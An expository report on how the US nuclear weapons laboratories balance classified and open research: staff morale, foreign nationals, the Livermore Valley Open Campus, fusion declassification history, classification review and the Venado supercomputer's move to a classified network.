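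Other weapons staff also felt unwanted. Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996, while more than 400 left. An engineer joked to McNamara that he and his colleagues were dinosaurs, and Gusterson remembered a weapons scientist who put a sign on his office door offering to work for food. The government later paid for powerful computers and new experiments so the laboratories could maintain the weapons without testing them, which eased some of their anxiety.

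The two anthropologists disagree about how designers responded to the new work. Several of Gusterson's interviewees at Livermore found it boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds". McNamara saw little of this boredom among the designers she met at Los Alamos. The laboratories may have differed, but the anthropologists also met different people. McNamara spent time with new designers who had chosen to take a two-year course in the subject and were unlikely to find it dull.

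By 2019, researchers outside the main weapons projects felt under pressure. Staff at all three laboratories told the National Academies panel that money for general science and engineering was not keeping pace with growing budgets. Some at one laboratory feared that it was becoming a services organisation. Others said that weapons managers were too pressed by deadlines to consider new research results. This suggests that weapons projects came first when time and money were short, but it does not show contempt for other science. All the researchers the panel met valued the combination of weapons work and science.

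Outside recruits may rank the two kinds of work differently. According to Lab Manager, an earlier National Research Council committee welcomed the laboratories' move into non-nuclear research because it could make them more attractive to top scientists. This argument fits Rosenthal's accounts of academics who kept their distance from secret work. A young physicist who joined an open project might gain standing among university colleagues but have less influence inside the laboratory than a designer of the same age.

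General complaints about morale are weak evidence about any of these differences. According to *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011), Gusterson said that morale at Los Alamos was then the worst in the laboratory's history, and he blamed policy decisions and poor management. Consistent with his timing, the 2020 panel reported that morale across the laboratories had largely been poor five to ten years earlier and had since made significant progress towards recovery. But almost everyone the panel met complained of stress and too little time to think, and research leaders gave a more positive account than their staff did.

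The panel told the three directors to check researchers' working conditions regularly and to ask the researchers themselves. A 2018 report in the same series had urged NNSA to survey its whole workforce because the agency needed objective evidence about staff attitudes. Such a survey would be much more useful here if it recorded each person's clearance, programme and citizenship. It could then show whether uncleared Americans and uncleared foreign nationals in the same building have the same complaints.

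### Citizens and foreign nationals

The exile that McNamara describes usually ends for Americans but usually does not for foreign nationals. The limits on jobs and promotion that Wilson describes may therefore last a foreign scientist's whole career at the laboratory, even if that scientist is an excellent colleague. The director's policy against discrimination in 2001 covered citizenship only "within the limits imposed by" federal law and the rules of the immigration service and the Energy Department.

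Being born abroad did not keep one designer out of the most secret part of Livermore. The man, who gave Gusterson his first interview, had escaped from North Korea as a young man, learned physics in the United States and gone into weapons work because he wanted to fight communism. If anything, his origins gave him a reason to be there that his colleagues could easily understand.

Citizenship did not always protect people from suspicion. Wilson wrote that a counterintelligence specialist who gave seminars at government sites had cast doubt on naturalised citizens of Chinese and Taiwanese ancestry. In 1999 an espionage investigation focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos. Some Asian American groups then called for a boycott of the Energy Department's laboratories, and Wilson reported that substantially fewer Asian Americans were applying to Los Alamos for jobs,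 postdoctoral positions and student places. Many of those applicants would have been eligible for a clearance.

*Los Alamos and Wen Ho Lee* (Bussolini, 2004) describes how the accusation against Lee changed his standing in the town. Bussolini grew up nearby, was friends with Lee's children and had Lee as a soccer coach, so he was not a neutral observer. He writes that many residents who had known the family for years came to suspect Lee was a spy. In his view, they assumed the government had secret information and gave it more weight than their own knowledge of him.

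## The Livermore Valley Open Campus

Escorts and security plans burden uncleared staff and foreign visitors most, and moving open research outside the fence reduces some of that burden. Sandia did this in California in 1981 with a laboratory to study how fuels burn. Thirty years later, Sandia and its neighbour, Lawrence Livermore, set aside 110 acres for open research of many kinds.

### The Combustion Research Facility

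Sandia's combustion laboratory grew out of weapons work. In the early 1970s Dan Hartley and Ron Hill, researchers at the California site, were using lasers to study turbulent gas flow, which mattered for the design of a weapon component. They bounced laser light back and forth through a gas and identified its molecules from the scattered light. The method also worked on flames. An oil embargo had just made fuel economy a national concern, and car makers had no comparable tools. Hartley and two colleagues proposed a combustion programme to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1973, and money for a research centre became available in 1978, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *History*.

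The Combustion Research Facility opened on 6 March 1981. Sandia put it outside the fences around its classified weapon areas so that people from companies and universities could work there. The facility's director, Sarah Allendorf, explained in Sandia's *After 40 years, Sandia's Combustion Research Facility still driving toward the future* that Sandia publishes the early-stage research and companies do the proprietary work that follows in their own laboratories. Rival engine makers can therefore all use the same results.

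One of those results, from the late 1980s, was ion imaging. A laser gives gas molecules an electric charge, and a detector records where they land, which shows their speed and direction. Chemists can then reconstruct the reaction that produced the molecules. Hundreds of laboratories now use the technique. The facility's researchers also wrote software for calculating combustion chemistry and developed a way to inject diesel fuel that could almost eliminate soot. With the engine maker Cummins, Sandia designed a diesel engine entirely by computer, which saved about 10% of the development time and cost. More than 200,000 Ram trucks use it, according to a 2024 column in the local outlet Pleasanton Weekly.

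Weapons work also drew on open research. Sandia's weapons staff used laser methods from the combustion facility to study what a fire does to a nuclear weapon, according to *Open Collaboration and Research Capabilities on the Livermore Valley Open Campus* (2015), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories' business case for two new campus buildings. By 2015, more than 100 scientists, engineers and technologists worked at the facility, alongside visitors from industry and universities.

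### Why the laboratories wanted a campus

By 2009 the combustion facility had been open for 28 years. It existed to serve partners such as car makers, but it was hard for them to visit even though it was outside the weapons fence. Bob Carling, who led the campus project at Sandia, said that year that if Toyota's top executives in Tokyo wanted to come the following week, the badging process would make it impossible (Sandia LabNews' *Livermore Valley Open Campus proposal gets green light from NNSA*). Staff often met foreign executives in a coffee shop instead.

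The laboratories also worried about recruitment. They wrote in their business case that many of the country's scientists and engineers were not US citizens, and that new employees were likely to change jobs within three or four years. They hoped an open site would attract people who would never have applied to work behind a fence, and that some would stay.

The open campus was also partly a way to make room for Sandia's weapons work, a motive missing from Sandia's publicity for outside partners. Its weapons staff in California had filled 95% of their space by 2015 and were hiring. Sandia planned to move about 150 people who did unclassified research or administration into a new building on the campus, which would free their offices in the limited area for classified programmes.

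### The boundary and the rules

When the Energy Department approved the idea in 2009, the laboratories were considering about 50 acres. By 2011 the plan covered 110 acres along Greenville Road, on the eastern edge of both sites. The strip runs from an area next to the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's fusion laser, to the combustion facility, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). Sandia gave up about 10% of its California property for the campus, according to Sandia Lab News (2024).

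The whole campus is a general access area bordering fenced property protection areas. Each building has its own security measures. In an early handout, *Livermore Valley Open Campus*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories promised "campus-like security" and separate business and operating rules to speed up work with outsiders. Visiting researchers may stay from a few hours to several months.

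The move removed the fence, but some paperwork remains. The southern half of the campus is still Sandia's premises, so a foreign researcher who spends several months in a laboratory there needs a security plan. Export controls apply on the campus as they do elsewhere. The campus therefore helps more with short meetings and public events than with the long stays that the laboratories say they want.

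Livermore's contractor manages the northern part of the campus and Sandia's manages the southern part, and California's regulators treat the two laboratories as separate facilities. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Analysis of Alternatives (AoA) of Open Collaboration and Research Capabilities* (2015), a building shared by both laboratories would have required new terms with each contractor and might have triggered an environmental review lasting 6 to 18 months. This may be one reason each laboratory planned its own building.

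### Plans and results

Architects the laboratories hired in 2010 sketched a campus that would grow over 30 years to 2.5 million square feet and as many as 4,000 people. By January 2015 the campus included more than 250,000 square feet, about a tenth of the sketched area, and some of that was in buildings that were already there, such as the combustion facility. In 2017 more than 200 researchers from Livermore's staff of over 6,500 worked on the campus, according to *Campus Capability Plan* (Adams, Arsenlis and colleagues, 2017). Only half of the 30 years have passed, but almost all of the sketched growth would have to come in the second half.

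| Project | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| High Performance Computing Innovation Center (Livermore) | Permanent building of about 100,000 square feet for 350 to 400 people | Opened in rented trailers in 2011; gained space in a new office building in 2021 |
| CREATE (Sandia) | 86,000 square feet, ready in September 2016 | Missing from both laboratories' current lists of campus facilities |
| Advanced Manufacturing Laboratory (Livermore) | Due in 2017 | Opened in 2020, with 14,000 square feet |
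| Integrative Bio Resilience Laboratory (Livermore) | Research on detecting and countering biological threats | In development in November 2025 |
| Prototyping Enclave (Livermore) | Help in getting from a prototype to large-scale production | In development in November 2025 |

The two largest projects, CREATE and the computing centre, fared worst. Neither had a realistic chance of money from Congress, because NNSA had already committed its construction list through 2038. CREATE was to house research on hydrogen, cybersecurity, manufacturing and medicine, along with Sandia's badge office and business staff. The computing centre was to help companies use supercomputers for design work, and its trailers had become so crowded that Livermore was delaying or turning down projects.

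To get around this, the laboratories proposed that a non-profit body lease land on the campus from the government for 35 years, borrow money to put up the buildings, and rent them to the laboratories for 15 years. They estimated that CREATE would cost $27 million to build this way, compared with $45 million as an ordinary government project.

NNSA asked the engineering firm Parsons for an independent analysis. Parsons ranked the leasing plan first and put the lifetime cost of the two buildings at $131 million in present value, against $165 million if the government built them. But it found that most of the saving came from assuming that a private landlord would run the buildings for about a third of what the laboratories spent per square foot. With equal running costs, government construction was roughly $20 million cheaper. The claim that leasing would save money was therefore weak, but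 leasing was still expected to deliver the buildings sooner, a serious advantage when the alternative was to wait until the late 2030s.

Livermore got NNSA's permission to look for a private partner for the computing centre, but Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA green-lights new open campus building* said that construction would need further federal approvals. In 2017 the building was still a proposal. In August 2021 Livermore opened an office building and a conference annex, which the computing centre shares with biology and manufacturing researchers and the industrial partnerships office, according to Thomas (2021), in *LLNL, NNSA and elected officials celebrate opening of Livermore Valley Open Campus*. There is less evidence about CREATE. Sandia's current description of the campus lists the combustion facility, a hydrogen centre and a biotechnology centre but not CREATE, so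 Sandia probably never built it.

Livermore's fact sheet of November 2025 lists two facilities as still in development. The bio-resilience laboratory is the more definite of the two. SamSearch's *New Integrated Bio-Resilience Laboratory (IBRL) 656* copies a procurement forecast that gives an expected call for bids in April 2027 and a value above $20 million. The Prototyping Enclave would help partners turn successful prototypes into products in energy, materials, fusion and defence. Livermore describes the whole campus as open and unclassified, but a building for defence prototypes may well hold export-controlled designs. Foreign partners might then find the enclave harder to enter than the manufacturing laboratory.

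The figures on use are encouraging but hard to interpret, and they don't measure research. The computing centre alone received more than 30,000 visitors and held 3,000 events, roughly 700 a year, between June 2011 and the summer of 2015. The campus held more than 620 events in 2023 and issued 1,540 guest passes, 18% of them to non-citizens, according to Pleasanton Weekly. The two sets of figures may count different things, so use may not have fallen, but there is no sign of strong growth.

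Partnerships are better evidence. More than 20 companies and academic groups have used the manufacturing laboratory since it opened. One of them, Vector Atomic, developed a precise navigation device that could replace GPS in a war. But the laboratories had industrial partners before the open campus existed. Sandia helped Goodyear cut its tyre design time by two-thirds, and from 2008 Livermore ran a computing project with 15 companies. Some of the newer partnerships would presumably have happened without the campus, though arranging badges would have taken more time.

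Almost everyone who has judged the campus a success works for one of the laboratories or relied on people who do. The Pleasanton Weekly columnist interviewed six of the campus's leaders and concluded that it had met its goal of increasing collaboration. Parsons was independent, but it was asked to compare ways of providing the buildings and relied on NNSA's judgment that the campus needed them. Neither the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, nor the Energy Department's inspector general appears to have examined whether the campus works.

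### Open researchers and their classified colleagues

The laboratories cited a 2013 survey of research on distance and collaboration to argue for building on their own land. The survey found that people are three to four times more likely to share technical knowledge with others within 500 metres than with those farther away. The laboratories used this finding to rule out renting offices in the town of Livermore, about three miles away.

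The same finding is a reason for caution about moving open researchers away from classified colleagues. Sandia chose a site for CREATE beside the combustion facility and close to its weapons staff, so the distance would have been small. But a fence is also an obstacle, mainly for the open researchers. A cleared engineer can walk out to the campus at any time, whereas an uncleared researcher needs an escort to return the visit, and a foreign one also needs an approved plan. Contact therefore depends on cleared staff making the trip. They can't describe a classified problem when they arrive, but they can ask a general question, such as how a metal behaves under pressure, and take the answer back.

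This arrangement suits outside partners, who were never going to see the classified work and can now reach their colleagues sooner. Uncleared employees no longer need escorts, but they may lose the chance conversations that come from sharing a corridor, even under escort. Some may also see a separate building as confirmation that they are outside the laboratory's main business, the "exile" that McNamara described at Los Alamos. Nobody has published a survey of campus staff that would show whether uncleared employees are better off overall.

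The best evidence that people do both open and classified work comes from hydrogen research. Sandia's California staff design the systems that store and deliver hydrogen isotopes inside warheads. According to the business case, the same experts also work with outside partners on fuelling systems for hydrogen vehicles, and both jobs require knowing how hydrogen affects aluminium alloys and other materials. This strongly supports the idea that open and classified research can benefit each other, because the experts can use what they know in both jobs without moving documents through the fence. An open building makes it easier for them to meet a car company, but they still have to remember in every meeting which facts about hydrogen storage are public.

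The laboratories wrote this while asking for money, and they did not say how many people divided their time. The figures on permanent moves are also of limited use. Sandia's Center for Cyber Defenders, a training programme for students, has taken more than 800 interns since 1999. Sandia hired at least 200 of them as full-time researchers, and 153 were still there in 2024, working on national security problems, according to Sandia Lab News. These figures show that students do go on from the programme to security work, but the hires can't be credited to the campus, because the programme is 12 years older and also runs in New Mexico.

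## Fusion research at Livermore

Like Sandia's experts on hydrogen storage, fusion researchers at Livermore have to remember which facts about their field are public. For fusion, that list has changed many times since Livermore opened in 1952. Fusion joins the nuclei of light atoms, usually the heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, and releases energy. Hydrogen bombs use it, and power stations might one day.

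Researchers try to produce fusion in the laboratory in two main ways. Magnetic fusion holds a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, inside a magnetic field. Inertial confinement fusion crushes a small capsule of fuel so quickly that the fuel burns before it can fly apart. The government declassified magnetic fusion research in 1958 but kept much of inertial fusion research secret until 1993.

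### Magnetic fusion

Livermore had a small magnetic fusion group from the start, according to a history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The group belonged to Project Sherwood, the Atomic Energy Commission's fusion programme. Its goal was a reactor, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all science and technology connected with nuclear energy Restricted Data (Sinkula, 2018, *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*).

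The secrecy ended in stages, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2002) lists by year. In 1955 the commission declassified its interest in Project Sherwood, the locations of the work and the fact that it involved isotopes of hydrogen. In 1957 it released general plasma theory, some older experiments and the fact that fusion devices had produced neutrons. In 1958 it opened the whole project except for any device with a weapons application. An entry for 1959 reads "All information on controlled fusion."

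The United States and Britain announced that they were declassifying their fusion research on the weekend before a large atomic energy conference in Geneva in 1958. The Soviet Union then declassified its own. Livermore soon benefited from the exchange. Its machines used stronger magnetic fields at the two ends of a cylinder to keep the plasma in, but the plasma became unstable and escaped. At a conference in Salzburg in 1961, Soviet scientists explained how they had stabilized their plasma by reshaping the magnetic field, and Livermore reproduced the result within months. Other instabilities remained a major obstacle.

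### Laser fusion

Laser fusion has much more in common with a hydrogen bomb than magnetic fusion does. In Livermore's main design, laser beams enter a small metal can called a hohlraum and heat its inner wall, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of fusion fuel. A hydrogen bomb also uses radiation to compress its fusion fuel, but the radiation comes from a fission explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Lasers and nuclear weapons* (1969) classed confining a plasma with electromagnetic fields alone as unclassified, and compressing it by the inertia of surrounding material as Secret.

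By 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission had classified research on any laser with a pulse energy above 1 kilojoule. The government later declassified laser fusion in stages, according to the Department of Energy. University scientists now use Livermore's fusion laser, which delivers about two thousand times the 1964 limit.

| Year | What the government declassified |
|---|---|
| 1972 | Using a laser to implode a pellet made of a single material |
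| 1974 | The design and performance of pellets with several layers |
| 1979 | The fact that trapped radiation can compress separate fuel in some targets |
| 1990 | Basic facts about hohlraums, and more results from small capsules |
| 1993 | Most information about laboratory hohlraums and capsules below set limits |
| 1998 | Results for unclassified types of capsule from experiments that used nuclear explosions |

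The 1972 decision came soon after the Atomic Energy Commission's *Lasers and their Applications* (1970) had listed laser implosion among the restricted topics. The 1990 rules drew very fine distinctions. Scientists could publish an approved sketch of a hohlraum without dimensions. For small capsules inside a hohlraum, they could publish how much an experiment had compressed the fuel, but not how much compression a calculation had predicted, presumably because the calculation revealed more about the laboratory's computer codes.

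The largest declassification came in December 1993, as part of Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary's openness initiative. It covered hohlraums that reach no more than 350 electronvolts, about 4 million degrees Celsius, and capsules that absorb less than 10 megajoules and measure less than a centimetre. Capsules remained classified, however, if they contained fissile material, imitated a specific weapon design or addressed specific questions of weapons physics. Two capsules of the same size could therefore be classified differently because of what their designers wanted to learn.

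The department also withheld detailed results from classified codes, including LASNEX, which simulates fusion targets. It released only totals and averages, such as the energy a capsule produced. The Department of Energy's *Declassification Determination* later declassified all LASNEX results for unclassified targets, except those covered by another rule.

Foreign competition was part of the reason for the 1993 decision. The announcement noted that researchers abroad were publishing their own work, much of which repeated classified American results, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore’s Laser Fusion Program* (1994). Livermore's scientists had reported their progress only in general terms.

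### One laser for weapons research and outside users

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), the laser that Livermore's weapon scientists and fusion researchers share, was completed in 2009. NNSA built it mainly for the weapons programme but runs it as a user facility, a large instrument that outside scientists may apply to use. Four programmes share its time, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Time Allocation and Experiment Scheduling*:

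- inertial confinement fusion
- stockpile science, which supports the maintenance of nuclear weapons
- discovery science, which is basic research
- other national security work

Each programme has a review panel drawn from the facility, the programme and the wider technical community. The discovery science panel judges proposals on scientific merit, and the others judge whether a team is likely to achieve its scientific, technical and programme goals. The NIF director uses their advice to draw up an annual plan, which Livermore's director sends to NNSA, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Individuals, Committees, and Programs*. A committee with a member from each programme then approves the schedule for a full year.

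Basic research gets a small share of the facility's time. Herrmann (2015) put discovery science at about 8%, with 44 shots in fiscal 2015 compared with 26 in the previous five years combined. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility*, the laser fired 417 shots in fiscal 2016, of which 165 were used to study extreme states of matter for the weapons programme and 146 to work towards ignition. The shares may have changed in the decade since. Outside teams that have used the laser before must say in a new proposal what they learned and list their publications, which gives them a reason to publish promptly.

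A visiting scientist collects a badge at Livermore's west gate. US citizens show an approved identity document, and foreign nationals show a permanent resident card or a passport and visa. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Data Access*, a Livermore scientist assigned to the experiment deals with the facility about data on the visitor's behalf. Outside users can see the approved shot schedule, but only users on Livermore's network can see a more detailed version.

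For a classified experiment, staff convert the facility to operate at the Secret Restricted Data level. They transfer control of the measuring instruments to a classified computer network, much as Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to one. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Classified Operations* describes this as routine, though a few instruments can't take classified data. The cameras that line up the target can't take classified pictures either, so the target's appearance must reveal nothing secret, even in a classified experiment.

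The National Ignition Facility is used for both basic science and weapons work. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026), a set of slides by the facility's director, lists basic-science projects for 2026 on plasmas like those around black holes, the interiors of white dwarf stars and the nuclear reactions in massive stars. The slides also report a shot that supported certification of the W87-1 warhead's ability to survive hostile conditions, and an award for the first experiment on the laser with weapons-grade plutonium. They do not give the results of the shot or the plutonium experiment.

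Open and classified experiments use the same laser, so its faults affect both. Delays in funding for repairs let damage to the laser's final optics build up, and by February 2026 the facility had temporarily cut its maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules.

### Open reporting of ignition

In December 2022, a capsule at NIF released more energy than the laser had delivered to the target. Livermore reported this publicly, although most of the facility's money comes from the weapons budget. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) reports that the scientists have since published a review of these experiments, covering the advances that led to ignition and their ideas for what should come next. In fiscal 2025, by Brunton's figures, the facility set a record of 8.6 megajoules from a 2.05-megajoule laser pulse.

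Livermore can do this partly because the 1993 rules let it release the energy yield and gain (energy produced divided by energy delivered) of unclassified capsules, even when the numbers come from a classified code. The 10-megajoule limit applies to the energy a capsule absorbs, so a capsule may produce any amount of fusion energy without exceeding it.

Livermore also openly discusses the military value of these experiments. Burning more fuel gives weapon scientists better data for their models, according to a magazine article by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2026) describes a test of X-ray windows that let radiation from the burning fuel reach materials outside the hohlraum. The windows worked, and the capsule still ignited. An outsider can learn how much energy a shot produced and roughly why the weapons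 programme wanted the shot, but not what the programme concluded about a warhead.

### From draft to publication

Results like these must go through review before publication. Los Alamos has described the steps, in Sinkula's handbook, in more detail than Livermore has.

Anyone who writes about a potentially classified subject must show the draft to a derivative classifier, one of the trained reviewers in the technical groups. The rule covers students and subcontractors as well as senior scientists. At Los Alamos the classifier is almost always a senior full-time employee who has a Q clearance and knows the subject. Classifiers must pass a test before they start and another every two years. They may judge only subjects the laboratory has assigned them. They consider what a reader could infer from the draft as well as what it states.

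A derivative classifier's approval is enough for a page on the laboratory's internal network, but not for publication. If the draft is in a classified subject area, the laboratory's Classification Office must review it too. The one exception is a paper that stays within a subject the laboratory has designated as unclassified in advance, provided the author sends it through the laboratory's release system. Derivative classifiers have no authority to check for export-controlled information, so that takes a separate review.

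An approved paper gets a release number. Sinkula's handbook is LA-UR-18-21417, though its title page still has the placeholder "LA-UR-18-xxxxx". Brunton's slides are LLNL-PRES-2015651. Livermore seems to follow much the same order, since one of its job advertisements mentions review by a derivative classifier, a confirming review by the classification office and a process for review and release.

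The scientists decide whether a result is worth publishing, but it may leave the laboratory only if these reviewers approve. The *Publication Policy* of the Jupiter Laser Facility, another Livermore laser, lets the lead investigator or team leader choose whether and where to publish.

An author who disagrees with a classification can first discuss it with the derivative classifier, who may consult another expert. The author can then appeal to the Classification Office. A written challenge can go from there through NNSA to the Energy Department's Office of Classification, or the author can write to that office directly. The handbook forbids retribution against anyone who makes a challenge.

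Neither laboratory seems to publish figures on how long review usually takes. A paper on a designated unclassified subject should move fastest because it needs fewer reviewers. A paper on a new subject that the guides don't cover probably takes much longer, since a derivative classifier isn't allowed to decide it.

The supply of reviewers must also affect the delay. In 2019 Diana Hollis, a classification analyst at Los Alamos who was about to retire, warned senior managers that the laboratory was losing classification experts faster than it could replace them. They put her in charge of the classification office, according to Del Mauro's *Protecting the enterprise* (2023). New analysts take a long time to train. In a job advertisement, *Classification Analyst (Scientist 3/4)*, Los Alamos National Laboratory asks for a graduate degree and six years' experience, or the equivalent, and says that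 training on the job can take another year.

### Unclassified substitute problems

Cleared scientists can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a problem that has the same physics as a classified one but different materials or conditions. The declassification record shows which choices are safe. A good example is opacity, or how strongly a material absorbs radiation, which matters in simulations of both stars and weapons. The 1993 decision on hohlraums kept some detailed measurements classified for elements with atomic numbers from 37 to 71, and for heavier elements above a certain temperature. Brunton presents data from a new NIF instrument for measuring opacity that include iron (26) and magnesium (12), which are both below that range. Uranium (92) is among the heavier elements. A physicist can therefore test an instrument and a theory on iron in public, and colleagues can apply the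 results to heavier elements in secret. Astronomers also need iron's opacity to model the Sun.

Scientists who want to publish can similarly choose the shape, material and pressure of an explosives experiment to keep it unclassified. Under a 1998 decision, an experiment is unclassified if its explosives don't resemble those of an implosion weapon. Scientists may also send strong shocks down a cylinder, as long as they don't design the experiment using classified material properties or push a material into a range of pressure and density where its behaviour is classified.

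However, the substitute must be a different problem. A capsule intended to imitate a particular weapon is classified even if it is small and contains only hydrogen. Authors may also have to leave out why they did the work. In both fusion capsules and weapons, layers of material can become unstable and mix as they implode. The 1993 decision declassified the data on mixing in unclassified fusion capsules, except for some results of classified codes, but kept secret whether and how weapon designers use the data. Outside experts can check the measurements and mathematics in a paper on this mixing, which partly answers the young Los Alamos designer's complaint that weapons work had no jury. They still can't judge whether the results apply to a weapon.

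### Unclassified facts that add up to a secret

Derivative classifiers also have to look for secrets that no single sentence contains. One of two ways Sinkula describes for this to happen is classification by association, in which two or more unclassified facts make a classified statement when combined in a particular way. Until 1988, for example, the government classified the link between the code names Halite and Centurion and fusion experiments that used nuclear explosions in Nevada. Someone can create an association by accident when adding a comment to an earlier email.

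Classification by compilation applies to a document as a whole. The document may contain many unclassified facts, often similar ones, whose selection, arrangement or completeness makes the collection worth protecting. A derivative classifier can classify a compilation only if an official guide covers the case; otherwise, a higher authority must decide. The classified compilation also carries a warning against using it as a source for classifying other documents, since its individual facts may be harmless.

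Los Alamos has a related rule, the Keystone Principle, which forbids dividing classified information into pieces that are all unclassified. An author therefore can't publish a secret result by splitting it between two papers. The rule is harder to apply when the pieces come from different people, because a reviewer sees one draft at a time, while a foreign laboratory can collect every paper Livermore has released. Reviewers can consider how a draft fits with what is already public, but they can't anticipate everything a reader might later add to it.

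The declassification record lists facts that the government has already declassified. The department published earlier editions, but it marked the 2002 edition Official Use Only and didn't publish it. It released the list after a freedom of information request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*.

### Caution and delay

The best argument for cautious review is that a delayed paper can still be released later, but a release can't be undone. The Energy Department can't reclassify Restricted Data once it has properly declassified it, and even where the law allowed reclassification, foreign readers would still have their copies. Reviewers also need technical knowledge, because a fusion paper's classification can depend on the atomic number of the sample.

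Hollis told Del Mauro that the reviewers are "not the police" and can help employees find a safe way to publish if they ask early enough. This is good advice for anyone planning an experiment, who can easily change the material before the shot but would have to repeat the experiment to change it afterward.

Critics of caution complain that it slows good work or keeps it from being published. The clearest case is that of Livermore's laser fusion scientists in the early 1990s, who watched foreign groups publish what Livermore already knew. This doesn't prove that every secret in the field was pointless, because readers could learn from a Japanese or German paper how a capsule behaves without learning which results American weapon designers relied on. But Livermore was losing recognition because of the secrecy, which protected less each year.

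When classified information appears in the open literature, cleared scientists also may not confirm or deny it, or comment on its technical merit. A Livermore physicist who sees a mistake in a foreign paper on a classified subject may have to leave it uncorrected.

Sinkula's handbook counts classifying a document too highly as misclassification, and says that honest mistakes rarely lead to a security infraction. A derivative classifier may still find it safer to say no, because a leaked secret can cause a scandal while an unpublished paper usually goes unnoticed. It is hard to tell how much research the reviews deter, because the laboratories can count only the papers that authors submit, not those that scientists decided weren't worth the trouble of writing.

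## The Venado supercomputer and AI models on classified networks

Supercomputers can rarely alternate between unclassified and classified work, as Livermore's fusion laser does. Los Alamos used its Venado supercomputer for unclassified science for about a year, then moved it to a classified network in 2025. Venado now runs reasoning models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for cleared staff at all three weapons laboratories. These models work through a problem in steps before answering.

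### Open science on Venado

Los Alamos opened Venado in April 2024. The computer maker HPE built it with NVIDIA chips, most of which combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI. The weapons and science programmes both had a claim on the machine from the start because both paid for it. Galen Shipman, a computer scientist at the laboratory, explained the joint funding in Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024).

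One of the open projects predicted how materials behave, atom by atom. Physicists do this with formulas that give the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The traditional formulas are fast but often inaccurate, and full quantum calculations, though accurate, are very slow. Danny Perez's team used quantum calculations to train machine-learning models that were much faster and kept most of the accuracy. Venado ran tens of thousands of these calculations a day, so the team could produce a new model within 24 hours instead of weeks, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). One possible use is choosing materials for fusion reactor walls. The team worked with a materials simulation centre in Germany and hoped eventually to train a single model that could describe any material.

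Other groups used Venado for research on DNA and disease treatment and on making the electricity grid more resilient.

### The move in 2025

In July 2024 Jim Lujan, who managed the supercomputing programme at Los Alamos, said that the laboratory would eventually transfer "a portion" of Venado to classified work. The laboratory had no timetable, and Nextgov/FCW reported that OpenAI's software would not run on Venado. But on 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado would move to a classified network, run OpenAI's models and serve researchers from all three laboratories. OpenAI's announcement that day didn't mention the classified network.

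That spring, Mark Chadwick, the associate director for simulation and computing, said that the plan had always been to move Venado to the secure network, and that the move had come quickly because AI was advancing so fast. The weapons programme may have understood the plan that way, but a scientist who had listened to Lujan in 2024 would have expected to keep using most of the machine.

In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then a new reasoning model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Vox dates the move to the classified network to August. On 1 May, however, Los Alamos described the move as already under way, and on 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said only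 that it had happened earlier in the year, so o3 was running on the classified network by that date at the latest.

The new work includes studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Scientists at the three laboratories type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model.

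The move cut off a number of scientific projects that were still running, according to Vox, which did not name them. Researchers without clearances can't log in to a classified network, so they and any foreign partners lost whatever access to Venado they had. Cleared scientists working on unclassified problems could keep using the machine only if their work fitted its new purpose, and their results would have to be reviewed before leaving the network.

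Researchers who lost access to Venado could apply for time on other machines, since all Los Alamos scientists and engineers can compete for open computing time through peer-reviewed proposals. The replacement that the laboratory promised for Venado has been delayed. In August 2025 the laboratory planned a new AI machine for basic research in 2026. In October Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) named two machines, Mission for classified work and Vision for unclassified work, and expected both in 2027 if Congress provided the money. By July 2026 it expected full deployment of the pair in 2027 and 2028 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers*, 2026). A third machine, Veritas, will serve research that the laboratory funds at its own discretion.

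The gap for open science will therefore last two years or more, a large part of the roughly three to five years that a Los Alamos supercomputer now lasts, according to Vox. Researchers should then get a much better machine, though too late for a postdoc whose contract ends in 2026. Los Alamos says each AI processor in Vision is designed for more than 12 times the AI performance of one in Venado.

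### Separate networks

Los Alamos names its networks by colour. The following table is based on slides by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2011) and on login instructions that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives its staff.

| Network | Use | Connection to the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Classified computing | None; physically disconnected from every other network |
| Yellow | Internal unclassified computing, the default | Behind a firewall, with strong authentication for users on the internet |
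| Turquoise | Unclassified supercomputing, including the Chicoma machine | Users log in from any location through a gateway |

Access to an unclassified network can still be restricted. In 2011 foreign nationals needed specific approval to use the yellow network, and those working remotely could reach it only from a computer owned by the US government. People who work on both classified and unclassified networks need separate accounts. At Los Alamos "SRN" stood for the classified network, while Sandia National Laboratories uses the same letters for an unclassified one.

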